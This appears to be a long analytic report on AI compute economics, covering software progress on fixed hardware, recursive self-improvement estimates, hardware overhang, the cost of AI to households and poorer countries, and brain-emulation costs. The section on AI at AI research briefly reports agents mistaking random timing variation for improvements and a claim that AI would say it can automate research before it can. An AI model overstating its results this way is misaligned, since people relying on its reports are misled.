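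Half of the innovations may account for more or less than half of the progress. The transformer contributed more than all the others in Gundlach's analysis, yet its original experiments took only about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP on a machine with eight GPUs, or about $30 of H100 time today. But experiments that small could not show how much the design would help at a thousand times the scale. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, by a University of Chicago team, reviews past advances and finds that the largest ones took a great deal of computation to develop and validate. Alex Paino, who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, has described many changes that looked good in small models and failed in large ones. On fixed hardware, researchers would probably keep having ideas at much the same rate but could test fewer of them at full size.

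### Could AI speed up software on fixed hardware?

AI systems that do AI research could find better methods, which would in turn make them better researchers. If this feedback loop were strong enough, progress would accelerate without new chips or additional people. But ideas get harder to find, so economists look at how much efficiency improves when the total research done so far doubles. Progress speeds up if efficiency more than doubles, because the gains outweigh the added difficulty of finding new ideas, and slows down if efficiency less than doubles.

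Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, argues that capability and efficiency must each pass this test. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, and efficiency is the amount of work it does on those tasks per unit of computation. If only efficiency improves, the company has plenty of AI labour for some tasks but has to wait for people to do the rest. Improving only capability spreads the same chips over more and more tasks without increasing the supply of AI labour.

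The model holds both the number of chips and the number of human researchers fixed, a stricter condition than a price plateau. Tadepalli estimates the returns from recent growth rates:

returns on efficiency = growth of efficiency ÷ growth of research effort = 0.92 ÷ 0.86 = 1.07

returns on capability = k × s × growth of time horizon ÷ ((1 − σ) × growth of research effort) = 3.45

The growth rates are in natural logarithms, so 0.92 means 2.5-fold growth a year. METR's time horizon grows at 1.93, and s is the share of that growth that Tadepalli attributes to software, 46%. k measures how quickly the work left to automate shrinks as AI becomes able to do longer tasks. Its value of 1.31 implies that each doubling of the time horizon automates about 60% of the remaining work. σ, which is 0.61, measures how well progress on one research task can compensate for a lack of progress on another.

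Both returns have to exceed 1. Tadepalli drew the inputs at random from plausible ranges 200,000 times, and both returns exceeded 1 in 49% of the draws. Tadepalli warns against reading this as a probability, since the ranges only span the published evidence. The finding that efficiency has the lower returns is more robust, because it held in 80% of the draws.

The efficiency figure is a weighted average of four very different estimates. Half the weight goes to a 3.2-fold yearly gain, which Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues inferred in *The Price of Progress* (2025) from the falling price of running open models. That estimate alone would give returns of 1.4. A sixth of the weight goes to the 9% yearly gain that did not depend on scale in the experiments with transformers and LSTMs. Using only that estimate would give returns of 0.1. The lower estimate fits the assumption of fixed hardware better,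 but it measures efficiency in training models, whereas the loop depends on efficiency in running them.

The model's larger gap is that it leaves out experiments. Even if AI researchers could write code a hundred times as fast, they would still have to wait for training runs to finish. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used 90% of its 2024 research computation on experiments and 10% on final training runs. Tadepalli gives an alternative growth rate for research effort, 1.15, that includes computation for experiments. Dividing 0.92 by 1.15 gives returns of 0.8, which is too low to sustain the loop.

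The need for experiments would limit progress less if more thinking could replace them. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to estimate whether it can from AI companies' past choices between staff and computation. They measured the elasticity of substitution, which is zero if the two must be used in fixed proportions and above 1 if one can readily replace the other. They got 2.58 when they counted all research computation, but −0.10, which is effectively zero, when they counted only experiments at the scale of the largest current models. Progress could accelerate on fixed hardware if the first estimate is right, but not if the second is. Ho and Whitfill conclude that the debate rests on shaky data and assumptions, and that experiments are the best way to get better evidence. Cunningham and colleagues suggest giving research teams random amounts of staff and computation or, more cheaply, asking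 managers what they could achieve with twice as much of either.

AIs that do research would also need chips to run on. OpenAI reported that the share of its research computation going to AI coding grew 100-fold in the six months to July 2026. If the number of chips is fixed, each additional AI researcher leaves less computation for experiments.

Cunningham and colleagues also estimated how strong the loop is now, using Epoch AI's capabilities index, on which Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7. They calculate that progress would sustain itself if each additional point made research at least 15% more productive. Anthropic's staff reported that AI made them four times as productive after a rise of 16 points. That works out to 9% per point, which is below the threshold, and the economists think the staff probably overestimated. However, the effect per point has been growing,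 so the loop could still pass the threshold.

### How good is AI at AI research?

In July 2026 METR (2026) set AI agents to work on the NanoGPT speedrun. It estimated from interviews that human contributors need about 16 hours, worth roughly $2,500, for each 1% gain in speed. The best agents were competitive with people up to a budget of about $3,000, enough for roughly the first 1% of improvement, and were worse value beyond that. Two older models, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, made no real progress and mistook random variation in the timings for improvements.

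Experiments accounted for 70–90% of the cost of most runs. That fits the view that experiments are the bottleneck, although METR thinks its setup was wasteful and the agents could have managed with fewer experiments.

Agents do worse when they have to decide what to investigate. Kirgis and colleagues gave agents the central questions of two unpublished research papers, six days, and thousands of dollars' worth of computation. MINT Lab's *Evaluations and Measurement* (2026) reports that the agents did all the engineering without help, but that the papers' original authors scored the results 2 out of 6 and 1 out of 6. The agents misjudged what would be worth publishing and were slow to abandon approaches that had failed. In October, Epoch AI wrote that AI could not yet automate AI research but would claim that it could.

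Such weaknesses matter because the slowest part of a process limits its overall speed. If AI does half of the work a hundred times as fast and people do the other half at the old speed, the project takes just over half as long as before. This is known as Amdahl's law, and AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* applies it to the same experiment. The limit would no longer hold if AI learned to do the remaining tasks, and AI is improving quickly. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reports that OpenAI's research organisation logs 3.1 working days of agent effort for every eight hours of human labour. In June 2026 the agents' total effort was still below that of the staff.

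AI can also get more out of existing chips. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, describes tests in which models tried to speed up software for Huawei's Ascend accelerators. Claude Opus 5 did best. These gains are limited, since a program that already uses half of a chip's peak speed can become at most twice as fast. AI that designed better chips could get hardware improving again, but expensive fabs would still have to make the chips, which would take years to reach buyers.

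### Would a late breakthrough be more sudden?

*Implications of a software-limited singularity* (Shulman and Sandberg, 2010) starts from Moravec's argument that software will soon follow cheap hardware, in a version that predicts human-level AI before 2060. Critics usually reply that people could have fast machines and still not know how to program them. Shulman and Sandberg consider what would happen if the critics were right and software, not hardware, were the last thing missing.

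*Why early singularities are softer* (Sandberg, 2010) argues that human-level AI should arrive early and gradually if hardware is the constraint, or late and abruptly if software is. If hardware is the constraint, the first human-level AI will appear as soon as somebody can afford a big enough machine. It will use nearly all of that machine, leaving little computing power for further copies, so AI's influence can grow only as fast as people build more hardware. If software is the constraint, hardware will have improved for years past the necessary level by the time somebody finds the missing idea. The AI's owners can then use the surplus computing power, called the hardware overhang, to run it very fast or in many copies at once. Sandberg thought the abrupt case more dangerous, because society would have little warning and the first developer would have a strong incentive to neglect safety.

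A plateau would make a late breakthrough less abrupt than the argument suggests. If price-performance grows 40% a year, a given budget can run 29 times as much after each decade of waiting for the software, but on a plateau the wait adds nothing. Sandberg mentioned deliberately slowing Moore's law as a way to limit the overhang, but doubted that anyone would want to do it.

But a plateau that began now would come too late to prevent an overhang. At its recent growth rate, the world's stock of AI chips will reach the equivalent of about 50 million H100s by the end of 2026. Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that the computing power under construction could support more AI agents than the United States has workers. If spending kept rising at its recent rate, a plateau would only slow the stock's growth from 2.6-fold to about 1.9-fold a year.

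Machine learning has also weakened the case that an early transition would be gentle. Sandberg assumed that the first human-level AI would nearly fill the machine it ran on, but today developers need far more computation to train a model than to run one copy of it. Training takes about three times as many operations per token as running the model, so a data center that trains a model on 40 trillion tokens in 100 days could produce up to 120 trillion tokens in the next 100. A copy that writes 50 tokens a second without pause produces 432 million in that time, so the data center could run up to 280,000 copies, though memory limits would reduce the number. Even an AI developed as soon as the hardware allowed would therefore provide a large workforce from the first day.

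If software improved through small, regular gains, human-level AI would come within reach of existing chips gradually, and forecasters could predict it by following the trend. The experiments with LSTMs suggest that progress may be less even and harder to predict, since one design change accounted for 72% of the gain, measured in doublings. Another change of that size could turn chips that companies already own into a much more capable workforce within months. The overhang would shrink only if companies stopped replacing their accelerators, and even then it would take several years to shrink much if each accelerator lasts about five years.

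## When does advanced AI become affordable to ordinary people?

Most of what AI can do today will probably cost very little within a few years, even if chips stop getting cheaper. But the newest and hardest work requires the best models, which have been getting more expensive to run. Ordinary people can expect to afford a given ability fairly soon after it appears, though they may never be able to afford the best AI of the day.

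### How fast existing abilities get cheaper

*The Price of Progress*, by Gundlach and colleagues, tracks the fixed-capability price from April 2024 to November 2025. The researchers took token prices from archived copies of Artificial Analysis' website and multiplied them by Epoch AI's counts of the tokens each model used on three tests. GPQA-Diamond consists of difficult science questions, AIME of competition mathematics, and SWE-bench Verified of bugs in real software. For each test, the researchers fitted a line:

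log(cost of taking the test) = a + b × score + c × time

The coefficient c measures how fast cost changes at a fixed score. The main results exclude any model that cost more and scored worse than an earlier one, since a price-conscious buyer would have no reason to choose it.

| Test | Yearly fall in price | 90% interval | Yearly fall, open-weight models only |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond | 5.3-fold | 2.4 to 11.5 | 4.6-fold |
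| AIME | 11.7-fold | 5.3 to 25.9 | 4.7-fold |
| SWE-bench Verified | 4.7-fold | 0.7 to 32 | – |

The paper summarizes this as the price falling 5- to 10-fold a year. The programming figure is based on only 13 prices, and its interval includes no fall at all. Within a single test, GPQA-Diamond, the price of the highest scores fell 31-fold a year, while the price of the lowest fell only 1.7-fold. The price of an ability falls quickly while the ability is new and more slowly afterwards.

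These rates are well below the top of Epoch AI's range of 9-fold to 900-fold a year. Gundlach and colleagues count the whole cost of running a test, so a model with cheap tokens doesn't count as cheaper if it uses many more of them. Their data also start later, so they miss the industry's first price cuts.

To find out why prices fell, the researchers looked at open-weight models, since competition should keep their prices close to cost. Those prices fell about 4.6-fold a year. The paper divides this by 1.43, assuming that hardware costs fall 30% a year, and attributes the remaining 3.2-fold or so to better algorithms. But the title of the Epoch AI estimate it cites gives a 30% yearly rise in performance per dollar, which is a factor of 1.3 and would leave about 3.5-fold for algorithms. Either way, better algorithms lowered prices more than better hardware did. Closed models got cheaper faster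 than open ones, and the paper attributes the difference to shrinking profit margins.

### Why the best models cost more to run

Over the same period, the cost of running whichever model had the top score rose 3- to 18-fold a year. Newer models were often larger, and they used more tokens because they reasoned at greater length before answering. This can outweigh falling prices. In the paper's example, if inference gets 10 times cheaper but a slightly better score takes 100 times as much inference, the new record costs 10 times as much as the old one.

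Among the best-value models, scores on GPQA-Diamond improved only about half as fast once the researchers held the cost of running the test constant. Spending mattered much less for mathematics and programming, perhaps because reinforcement learning improved those skills without making each answer more expensive.

Agents cost more to run because they work for hours and keep rereading their notes and files. In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, the philosopher Toby Ord compares their cost with the time a person would need for the same work. He estimates that GPT-5 cost about $13 per hour of human work it replaced on 45-minute tasks, but about $120 per hour on two-hour tasks, which were near the limit of what it could do. He sees moderate evidence that such hourly costs are rising exponentially.

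METR's data also support a more optimistic reading. Successive models have not clearly become more expensive relative to human pay, and the time horizon grows almost as fast when AI may spend only 1/32 of what a person would charge. At the rate METR used for its speedrun, a person would charge $6,250 for a 40-hour task, so an agent with the 1/32 limit could spend just under $200.

Even on this view, the best AI gets more expensive in dollars. If an agent always costs the same fraction of a person's wage, the bill for the longest task it can do grows as fast as its time horizon, which is 3.3-fold a year at the old pace. A company still saves money if it would otherwise have hired somebody. But households would rarely have paid for 40 hours of expert work, so the size of the bill matters more to them.

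In 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 cost more per task than the model it replaced, but GPT-6 Astra matched Fable 5.1's score at less than half the cost, and Fable 5.2 then cut the price per token by 20%. For a fixed set of tasks, the cost of using the best models was no longer clearly rising fast. The most ambitious work cost far more, and METR gave agents budgets of thousands of dollars for a single research problem.

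### From $1,000 to $1

Suppose an AI system can do a certain job today for $1,000, and that most people would use it freely at $1. The waiting time depends on how fast software and hardware improve:

years = ln(1,000) ÷ ln(yearly software gain × yearly hardware gain)

| Yearly software gain | Hardware improves 1.3-fold a year | Hardware stands still |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 5.1 years | 6.3 years |
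| 1.5-fold | 10.3 years | 17.0 years |
| None | 26.3 years | never |

As with the cost of training, a hardware plateau matters little while software improves threefold a year. If software improvement slows to 1.5-fold a year, the same plateau delays affordability by almost seven years. Hardware therefore matters most once software gains fade, and hardware and software gains could well fade together. Developers distil many cheap models from expensive ones, so slower progress at the frontier would leave them fewer new abilities to copy, and the steep price falls that follow each new ability would become rarer.

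The table uses a lower rate for hardware than the 40% a year for AI arithmetic, because text generation is often limited by memory speed, which has improved much more slowly.

### What a subscription buys

Most people use a free AI service or pay a flat monthly fee instead of paying by the token. OpenAI set the usual fee when it began charging $20 a month for ChatGPT Plus in 2023. At Fable 5.2's list price of $40 per million output tokens, a 500-token chat answer costs 2 cents, so $20 a month would cover about 1,000 answers from one of the best models.

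At list prices, an agent that writes 50 tokens a second uses up $20 in less than three hours. In an eight-hour day it writes 1.44 million tokens, which cost $58 before any charge for the tokens it reads. A provider's costs are lower than its list prices, and many subscribers use much less than they pay for, but no company could let every $20 subscriber run an agent all day.

Companies handle this with usage limits and more expensive plans. OpenAI introduced a $200-a-month plan in December 2024. At list prices, $200 pays for about 28 hours of the same agent's output, or three and a half working days. Running it for 22 working days would cost about $1,270, which is reasonable for a business that saves a salary but too much for most households.

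If computing stopped getting cheaper, providers might keep the $20 price but tighten usage limits or answer more questions with smaller models. Subscribers would find it hard to tell how much they had lost. A shortage of capacity has the same effect. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (June 2026) reported that demand for tokens seemed to be growing much faster than the computing power available to produce them. Free users are likely to feel such a shortage first because they bring in the least money.

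### Running a model at home

A person with a good enough computer can avoid fees and limits by downloading an open-weight model. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that a single Nvidia RTX 5090, a gaming GPU costing less than $2,500, could run models as good as the best models from 6 to 12 months earlier. For example, a Qwen model from July 2025 scored 53 on Artificial Analysis' index, one point more than OpenAI's o1, which was released in December 2024. The best closed model had reached 68 by July 2025. Epoch warns that the real lag may be longer, because developers often tune small models to do well on particular tests.

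The best open models of any size are closer to the frontier. Since January 2026, they have trailed closed models by an average of four months, according to Epoch AI. But a short lag can still mean a large difference in ability when progress is fast. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) found in June 2026 that the open model GLM-5.2 matched a closed model only 3.4 months older. On a newer version of Artificial Analysis' index, GLM-5.2 scored 51, while Claude Fable 5 already had 60.

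Few homes can run these larger models. The RTX 5090 GPU has 32 gigabytes of memory, enough for at most 64 billion parameters (the numbers that make up a model) if each takes 4 bits. At the same precision, a model with a trillion parameters needs 500 gigabytes, or 16 of these GPUs. Because memory gets cheaper slowly, the size of model a household can afford to run doubles only about every eight years. Home AI has improved mainly because developers keep fitting more ability into small models, and that would continue for some time even if computing stopped getting cheaper.

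A home computer also sits idle most of the time. If its owner uses a $2,500 GPU for one hour a day over four years, each hour costs $1.71, plus electricity and the rest of the machine. The same money would pay for a $20-a-month subscription for more than ten years. Running a model at home makes sense for people who use it heavily, have no reliable internet connection, or want to keep their data private. It also protects them if a provider raises its prices or withdraws a model.

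The memory shortage has weakened the case for buying a machine to run AI at home. Burke, Williams and Thang (2026), in *Memory Companies Have Destroyed the Consumer Market*, found that the price of a 64-gigabyte set of DDR5 memory rose from $240 to between $1,300 and $1,400 in a year. Epoch's estimate of how far AI on home machines lags behind the best AI predates this increase, so the lag for the same budget is probably longer now.

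### What the shortage did to phones and computers

Even people who use AI only over the internet need a device, and devices have become much more expensive. *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more* (Gangwar, 2026) reports IDC's December 2026 forecast. The table adds figures for cheap phones from GeekRadar's *IDC cuts its 2027 forecast for sub-$200 phones by about 105 million* (2026). Some of the earlier values are calculated from the forecast's percentages.

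| | 2025 | 2026 (forecast) | 2027 (forecast) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phones shipped | 1.27 billion | 1.09 billion | 953 million |
| Average phone price | $455 | $585 | $682 |
| Phones under $200 shipped | 533 million | – | 180 million |
| PCs shipped | 296 million | 255 million | 227 million |

Phone shipments have already begun to decline. In the third quarter of 2026, they were 22% lower than a year earlier, according to IDC's *Global Smartphone Shipments Drop Record High of 22% in Q3 2026* (2026).

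The average price rises by half in two years partly because cheap phones disappear, so the price of a typical phone doesn't necessarily rise as much. If phones under $200 sell for about $130 on average and no price in either group changes, the smaller share of cheap phones would by itself raise the overall average from $455 to about $585, which is more than half of the forecast increase. However, some of those phones are still sold and have just become too expensive to count as cheap.

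Higher memory costs raise the price of cheap phones proportionally more because memory makes up a larger share of their cost. An extra $30 for memory adds 30% to the price of a $100 phone but 3% to the price of a $1,000 phone. Manufacturers shipped 173 million phones under $100 in 2025, according to IDC's *Smartphone Shipments Set for Record 16.7% Drop in 2026* (2026). Shipments of these phones fell by almost 60% in the second quarter of 2026. IDC forecast that Android shipments would fall 24.3% in 2026 and iPhone shipments 1.3%.

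Hunt (2026), in *Think PC prices are bad now?*, reports that memory and storage costs are also pushing affordable PCs out of the market. IDC expects PC prices to rise 15.7% in 2027, with no relief before the second half of 2028. It has also declared the era of the cheap smartphone over for good, but the evidence doesn't support a claim that strong. Memory makers are now selling far above cost, and cheap phones could return if a glut follows the shortage, as one did in the 1990s.

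### Will ordinary users end up in a slow lane?

In *The Decline of Computers as a General Purpose Technology* (2018), Thompson and Spanuth warned that slower progress would split computing into a fast lane and a slow lane. For decades, nearly everyone bought the same general-purpose processors. Each sale helped pay for the next generation, which attracted more buyers.

Like Rodney Brooks, Thompson and Spanuth expected slower progress in general-purpose chips to favour specialised ones. They calculate how much faster a specialised chip has to be to be worth buying:

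speed-up needed = (e^(rT) − 1) ÷ (rT)

Here r is the growth rate of general-purpose price-performance, in natural logarithms. T is how many years a buyer could keep buying new general-purpose chips for the price of one specialised chip. Developing a specialised chip costs about $30 million in their model. As the maker sells more copies, each one costs less and T gets shorter.

| Speed-up from specialising | Chips needed if general-purpose chips improve 48% a year | Chips needed if they improve 8% a year |
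|---|---|---|
| 100 times | 83,000 | 15,000 |
| 10 times | 167,000 | 27,000 |
| 2 times | 1,000,000 | 81,000 |

When buyers switch to specialised chips, less money is left for improving general-purpose ones. General-purpose chips then improve even more slowly, which leads more buyers to switch. The users left behind are those whose programs, such as databases, gain little from specialisation, and those, such as climate scientists, who need too few chips to cover the cost of designing a specialised one.

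The 8% rate comes from the official US price index, which probably understated progress, so the thresholds may not have dropped as far as the table suggests. But the split has happened. AI arithmetic has been getting cheaper much faster than some kinds of scientific computing.

This division depends on the kind of work and on how many people want it done, so wealth alone does not get someone into the fast lane. It does help, since a company like Google can order enough chips to justify its own design. But AI is in the fast lane, so a student with a free chatbot account benefits from the same accelerators as a bank. Thompson and Spanuth worried that general-purpose chips would lose funding. They did not consider the danger that the shortage exposed in 2026, when AI companies outbid phone and PC makers for the factory capacity used to make memory.

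Expensive hardware need not exclude ordinary users, mainly because they can share it through cloud services. Thompson and Spanuth expected cloud companies to combine the demand of many small users, and this has happened on a huge scale. Someone who needs an H100 for one hour a week can rent it for about $140 a year at the October 2026 rate, instead of paying $26,000 for the chip.

Sharing a language model saves even more. To write one token, a chip has to read the model's parameters from memory, which usually takes longer than the arithmetic. If 50 people are waiting for answers, the chip can read the parameters once and use them to write a token for each person. A home GPU with one user reads all the parameters for each token and leaves most of its arithmetic circuits idle. If computing stopped getting cheaper, sharing would matter more, because households could no longer count on next year's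 GPU to make up the difference.

People who rent computing power depend on whoever owns the machines. Burke and colleagues report that small businesses that can no longer afford new servers have had to rent, and that Amazon expects expensive hardware to bring it more cloud customers. In a shortage, providers can raise rents or run out of chips, and large customers with long contracts get capacity first. Cloud services therefore protect ordinary users well against high purchase prices for chips, but much less well against shortages.

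### Affordability in poorer countries

The same price takes a larger share of income in poorer countries. Economic output per person in 2024 was about $85,000 in the United States, $13,000 in China and $2,700 in India, and it was below $1,000 in some of the poorest countries. The table shows several costs as a share of a year's output per person. Typical incomes are lower than output per person, so these costs take up more of a typical income than the table shows.

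| Cost | United States | China | India | Country at $1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $20 subscription for a year | 0.3% | 1.8% | 9% | 24% |
| $200 subscription for a year | 2.8% | 18% | 89% | 240% |
| $2,500 GPU, spread over four years | 0.7% | 4.8% | 23% | 63% |
| $100 phone | 0.1% | 0.8% | 3.7% | 10% |
| $200 phone | 0.2% | 1.5% | 7.4% | 20% |

The United Nations Broadband Commission considers basic internet access affordable if it costs less than 2% of average income. By that standard, a $20 subscription is affordable in China and far too expensive in India. Companies can charge less where people earn less, and in August 2025 OpenAI began selling a cheaper plan in India for 399 rupees a month, a little under $5. That is about 2% of India's output per person. Such discounts are easy to offer for conversation, which costs the provider little, but hard to offer for agents, because an hour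 on an accelerator costs about as much whether the customer lives in Mumbai or Chicago. A day's output from the agent described earlier costs $58, which is about six hours of average income in the United States and eight days of average income in India.

Free AI services still require a phone and a connection, so the poorest users may lose more from the disappearance of the $100 phone than from any change in the price of AI. IDC forecast in May 2026 that phone shipments would fall 23% over the year in the Middle East and Africa, compared with 6.3% in North America, according to TelcoNews. People can keep old phones longer or buy used ones, and a chatbot that runs in a data center works on a phone with little memory, but getting access is harder for people who don't yet own a phone.

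Falling prices eventually make up for lower incomes. If an AI service takes a certain share of income in the United States today, it will take the same share in a poorer country after:

delay in years = ln(ratio of incomes) ÷ ln(yearly fall in price)

| Yearly fall in the fixed-capability price | Delay for India | Delay for a country at $1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 5-fold | 2.1 years | 2.8 years |
| 3-fold (software only) | 3.1 years | 4.0 years |
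| 1.5-fold (slow software only) | 8.5 years | 11 years |
| 1.3-fold (hardware only) | 13 years | 17 years |

The calculation assumes that incomes stay the same and that sellers charge one price everywhere, so rising incomes or discounts in poorer countries would shorten the delays. At recent rates of progress, a hardware plateau would make people in India wait about one more year for each new ability. If software progress slowed as well, they would wait most of a decade. Even a delay of 2.1 years would matter at the old pace, because the time horizon grows about 13-fold in that time. When an Indian user could afford an agent that does an hour's work, an American spending the same share of income might have one that does 13 hours' work.

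## When would uploads become affordable?

On today's chips, an emulated brain would probably cost thousands of dollars an hour to run. If price-performance keeps growing by 30% to 50% a year, a fairly simple emulation could cost $10 an hour in 14 to 22 years. If price-performance stops improving, it might never get that cheap. But somebody would first have to scan a brain and learn how its parts behave, and the cost of that work depends far more on microscopes and laboratories than on chips.

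### What it costs to make an upload

Neurons, the brain's nerve cells, send each other brief electrical pulses called spikes. Spikes pass from one neuron to the next through synapses, whose strengths store much of what a person has learned. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons and between 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁵ synapses.

To copy a brain, researchers would preserve it after death, cut it into very thin slices and photograph them at a resolution of 10 to 20 nanometres. Software would then trace each neuron through the images, and people would correct its mistakes. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) estimates that the first complete wiring map, of a worm with about 300 neurons, cost $16,500 per neuron in the 1980s. Recent maps of young zebrafish cost about $100 per neuron.

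That is a fall of about 13% a year. The project's short summary, *State of Brain Emulation 2025* (2025), shows the cost approaching $1 per neuron by 2030, which would require a fall of more than half every year. At $1 per neuron, a human brain would cost $86 billion.

Two developments give some reason to expect costs to fall faster. In *Building Brains on a Computer* (2026), Schons describes a method that swells brain tissue to 20 times its size, so that cheap light microscopes can replace electron microscopes, and a Google program that cuts the human work of correcting traces about 80-fold. In 2023 the Wellcome Trust, a British research charity, expected those corrections to cost $7–21 billion for a single mouse brain. Schons now thinks the whole mouse map could cost about $100 million. He simply multiplies the cost for a mouse by 1,000 to estimate that the first human map would cost about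 $100 billion and later ones tens of billions each.

A plateau in computing prices would affect only part of this bill, mainly data storage. Images of a mouse brain would fill about 500 petabytes, so images of a human brain might need 500 exabytes. At the 3 cents a gigabyte that Backblaze paid in 2017, the drives would cost $15 billion, though compression could reduce that considerably.

A wiring map does not show how strongly each neuron responds to its inputs or how its synapses change with experience. Researchers have to learn this by recording activity in living brains, and they have never recorded every neuron in any animal. Their best recordings of the worm cover about half of its neurons for a few minutes. *State of Brain Emulation 2025* names the lack of such data, not hardware or algorithms, as the main barrier. The rules that govern how neurons respond and synapses change are probably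 similar across people, so researchers might need to work out most of them only once, but each person would still need their own scan.

How much the scan matters depends on how many copies share its cost:

cost per hour = scanning cost ÷ (number of copies × hours each copy runs) + running cost

If one copy ran for 50 years without pause, a $100 billion scan would add about $228,000 to the cost of each hour. Spread across a million copies, the scan would add 23 cents to each copy's hourly cost. A company that wanted a large workforce could almost ignore the cost of scanning, but a person uploading only themselves would have to pay all of it. If scanning reached $1 per neuron in 2030 and then resumed its old decline of 13% a year, a personal scan would take another century to fall to $100,000, however cheap chips became.

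### Why estimates of the computation differ so widely

Nobody knows how much detail an emulation has to include. In 2008 Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute published a roadmap that estimated the requirements at several levels of detail. They also estimated when $1 million would buy enough computing speed, using a slow price trend from ordinary computers and a fast one from supercomputers.

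| What the emulation tracks | FLOP/s | Memory (terabytes) | Year when $1 million buys the speed (fast trend – slow trend) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups of neurons | 10¹⁵ | 50 | 2008 – 2023 |
| Single neurons and their spikes | 10¹⁸ | 8,000 | 2019 – 2042 |
| Electrical activity within each neuron | 10²² | 10,000 | 2033 – 2068 |
| Chemicals within each neuron | 10²⁵ | 1 million | 2044 – 2087 |
| Proteins within each neuron | 10²⁶ | 10 million | 2048 – 2093 |
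| Every molecule | 10⁴³ | 3 × 10¹⁴ | 2111 – 2201 |

The increase from 10¹⁸ to 10²² comes from dividing each neuron into about 10,000 compartments. That makes 10¹⁵ compartments with ten changing quantities in each, and the computer performs 1,000 operations on every quantity each millisecond. Sandberg and Bostrom concluded that if this level of detail was enough, human emulation should be possible before 2050. Their dates assume Moore's law continues unchanged.

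So far, the price of computing for the simpler spiking model has been between the two trends. At the H100's 2025 price, the 10¹⁸ FLOP/s it needs cost about $26 million. If price-performance grows by 40% a year, that will fall to $1 million in about 2035.

Joseph Carlsmith's *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Open Philanthropy, 2020) gives a much lower figure, but it estimates the computation needed to do any task a brain can do, whether or not the machine works like a brain. Carlsmith thought it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s would be enough, and gave less than a 10% chance that more than 10²¹ FLOP/s would be needed.

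His preferred method counts spikes. If each neuron fires between once a second and once every ten seconds, 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ spikes cross synapses each second. At 1 to 100 operations per spike, that comes to 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. A separate figure supports the spike count. According to *Scalable Construction of Spiking Neural Networks using up to thousands of GPUs* (2025), a patch of cortex smaller than a square millimetre can produce a billion of these synaptic crossings a second. The human cortex covers about 200,000 square millimetres, which implies at least 2 × 10¹⁴ crossings a second.

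Other methods give less consistent results. Open Philanthropy's *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes to Match the Human Brain* describes estimates that start from the retina, the layer of neurons at the back of the eye, and scale up to the whole brain. Hans Moravec assumed that the retina detects edges and motion, which leads to 10¹² to 10¹⁵ operations a second for the brain. Neural networks that predict what the retina's cells do need far more computation, and scaling them up gives 10¹⁶ to 10²⁰. AI Impacts (2015) estimated 10¹⁶ to 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s from how much data the brain moves between neurons.

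Much of the gap between Carlsmith's 10¹⁵ and the roadmap's 10¹⁸ comes from how often the computer updates each synapse. The roadmap assumes 1,000 updates a second, even when no spike arrives. (Its inputs multiply to 10¹⁹, but a factor of ten is small compared with the other uncertainties.) Carlsmith counts an update only when a spike arrives, about once a second or less. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that doing the same in an emulation would reduce the computation by a few orders of magnitude. The reduction is smaller if neurons fire often, because the computer also has to track which spike arrives when. It also applies mainly to synapses, since the voltage inside a detailed model neuron changes continuously.

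Carlsmith's figure is therefore a poor guide to the price of an upload. A machine that only has to do a person's job can leave out anything the job doesn't require, but an upload also has to keep the person's memories and temperament, which may depend on details that no test of ability would reveal.

### What the largest simulations leave out

Supercomputers can already simulate as many neurons as a human brain contains. In 2024 researchers at Fudan University in China simulated 86 billion neurons and 47.8 trillion synapses on 14,012 GPUs. Schons reports that the simulation ran at 1/120 of the brain's speed and covered about five minutes of activity, so it took about ten hours. The GPUs spent much of that time waiting for messages from one another.

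A 2025 simulation on the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku covered much less of a brain, but in more detail. It included nine million neurons and 26 billion synapses of a mouse's cortex and used 145,728 of the machine's nodes, each a small computer.

The largest human-scale simulation is a Chinese one from September 2026. In *CerebroSim*, Feng, Lyu and colleagues (2026) simulated 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses on 18,432 nodes of the LineShine supercomputer. They report how well the program uses additional processors, but not how fast it runs compared with a living brain.

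None of these human-scale simulations copies a particular person's brain. Feng and colleagues used brain scans to set how densely regions connect, but assigned each synapse a random strength and delay. The simulated neurons follow one of the simplest neuron models, and the synapses never change, so the simulated brain can't learn.

Random synapses also make the memory problem look easier than it is. The program can save memory by discarding synapses and regenerating them from the same random seed whenever a spike arrives. In a test on a small part of the brain, this and a more compact index cut memory use to 22% of the original. A real person's synapses hold memories, so no program could regenerate them from a seed. Sandberg and Bostrom raised the same objection to a 2005 simulation with 10¹⁵ synapses, which took 50 days to simulate one second.

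The closest thing to an emulation so far is a model of a fruit fly's brain. In 2024 researchers at Berkeley modelled all 140,000 of its neurons using a wiring map from a real fly. When they gave the model simulated sugar, it responded much as a real fly's brain does. But they silenced most of the brain during the test, and the model could not fly, learn or court a mate.

### What an hour would cost

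Suppose an accelerator does 10¹⁵ FLOP/s and rents for $3 an hour. An emulation that needs 10¹⁸ FLOP/s would use 1,000 accelerators and cost $3,000 an hour. The table shows how long the cost of emulations of different complexity would take to fall to $10 an hour.

| Computation needed (FLOP/s) | Cost per hour today | Years to $10 at 49% growth | At 30% | At 10% | On a plateau |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
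| 10¹⁵ | $3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10¹⁷ | $300 | 9 | 13 | 36 | never |
| 10¹⁸ | $3,000 | 14 | 22 | 60 | never |
| 10²² | $30 million | 37 | 57 | 156 | never |

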